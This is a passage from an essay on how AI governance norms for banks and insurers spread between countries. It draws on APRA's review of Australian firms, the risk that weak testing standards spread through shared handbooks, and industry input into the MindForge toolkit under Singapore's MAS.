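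Sceptics doubt that safety norms change companies' behaviour much when they reach a new country. Their best evidence comes from Australia, where supervisory expectations for AI rest on binding standards. In late 2025, APRA reviewed how firms used AI and found that all of them were adopting it but few had put governance into practice, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*. Most firms accepted that existing standards applied to AI but tended to treat it as "just another technology".

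APRA also found that firms relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries, according to Capital Brief's *APRA warns banks, super funds and insurers have fallen behind*. A contract can require a supplier to provide information, but a bank learns little about a product's risks if it only collects that information and doesn't test the product. Warnings about cyberattacks were also slow to take effect. Months later, participants in the roundtables described in ASIC and APRA's *Resilience at frontier AI speed* still thought the industry needed to move from awareness to action.

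The second objection is that weak norms spread as easily as strong ones, and perhaps more easily because they cost less to follow. Suppose a group of firms finds monthly testing of customer-facing AI too expensive and writes "periodic testing" into a shared handbook. Consultants copy the phrase, and multinationals put it in group policies that apply in 40 countries. A regulator with only three AI specialists then adopts it because every bank already uses it. A stricter regulator that asks for monthly tests now seems unusually demanding, although nobody has shown that less frequent tests are enough.

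Firms are well placed to influence norms in this way because they often know more about AI than their supervisors. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that a survey of 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI suppliers and 130 financial authorities found that regulators trail banks in AI. In MindForge, companies that sell AI to banks helped with a toolkit that covers how banks should check their suppliers. Nothing published suggests that these companies weakened the advice, which might have been unworkable without their technical help.

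MAS can examine the Singapore offices of the consortium's members, check whether "proportionate" has come to mean "minimal" in practice, and revise the handbook. A bank in Manila that copies the handbook adopts the firms' methods without that supervision, unless its own central bank checks how it uses them.
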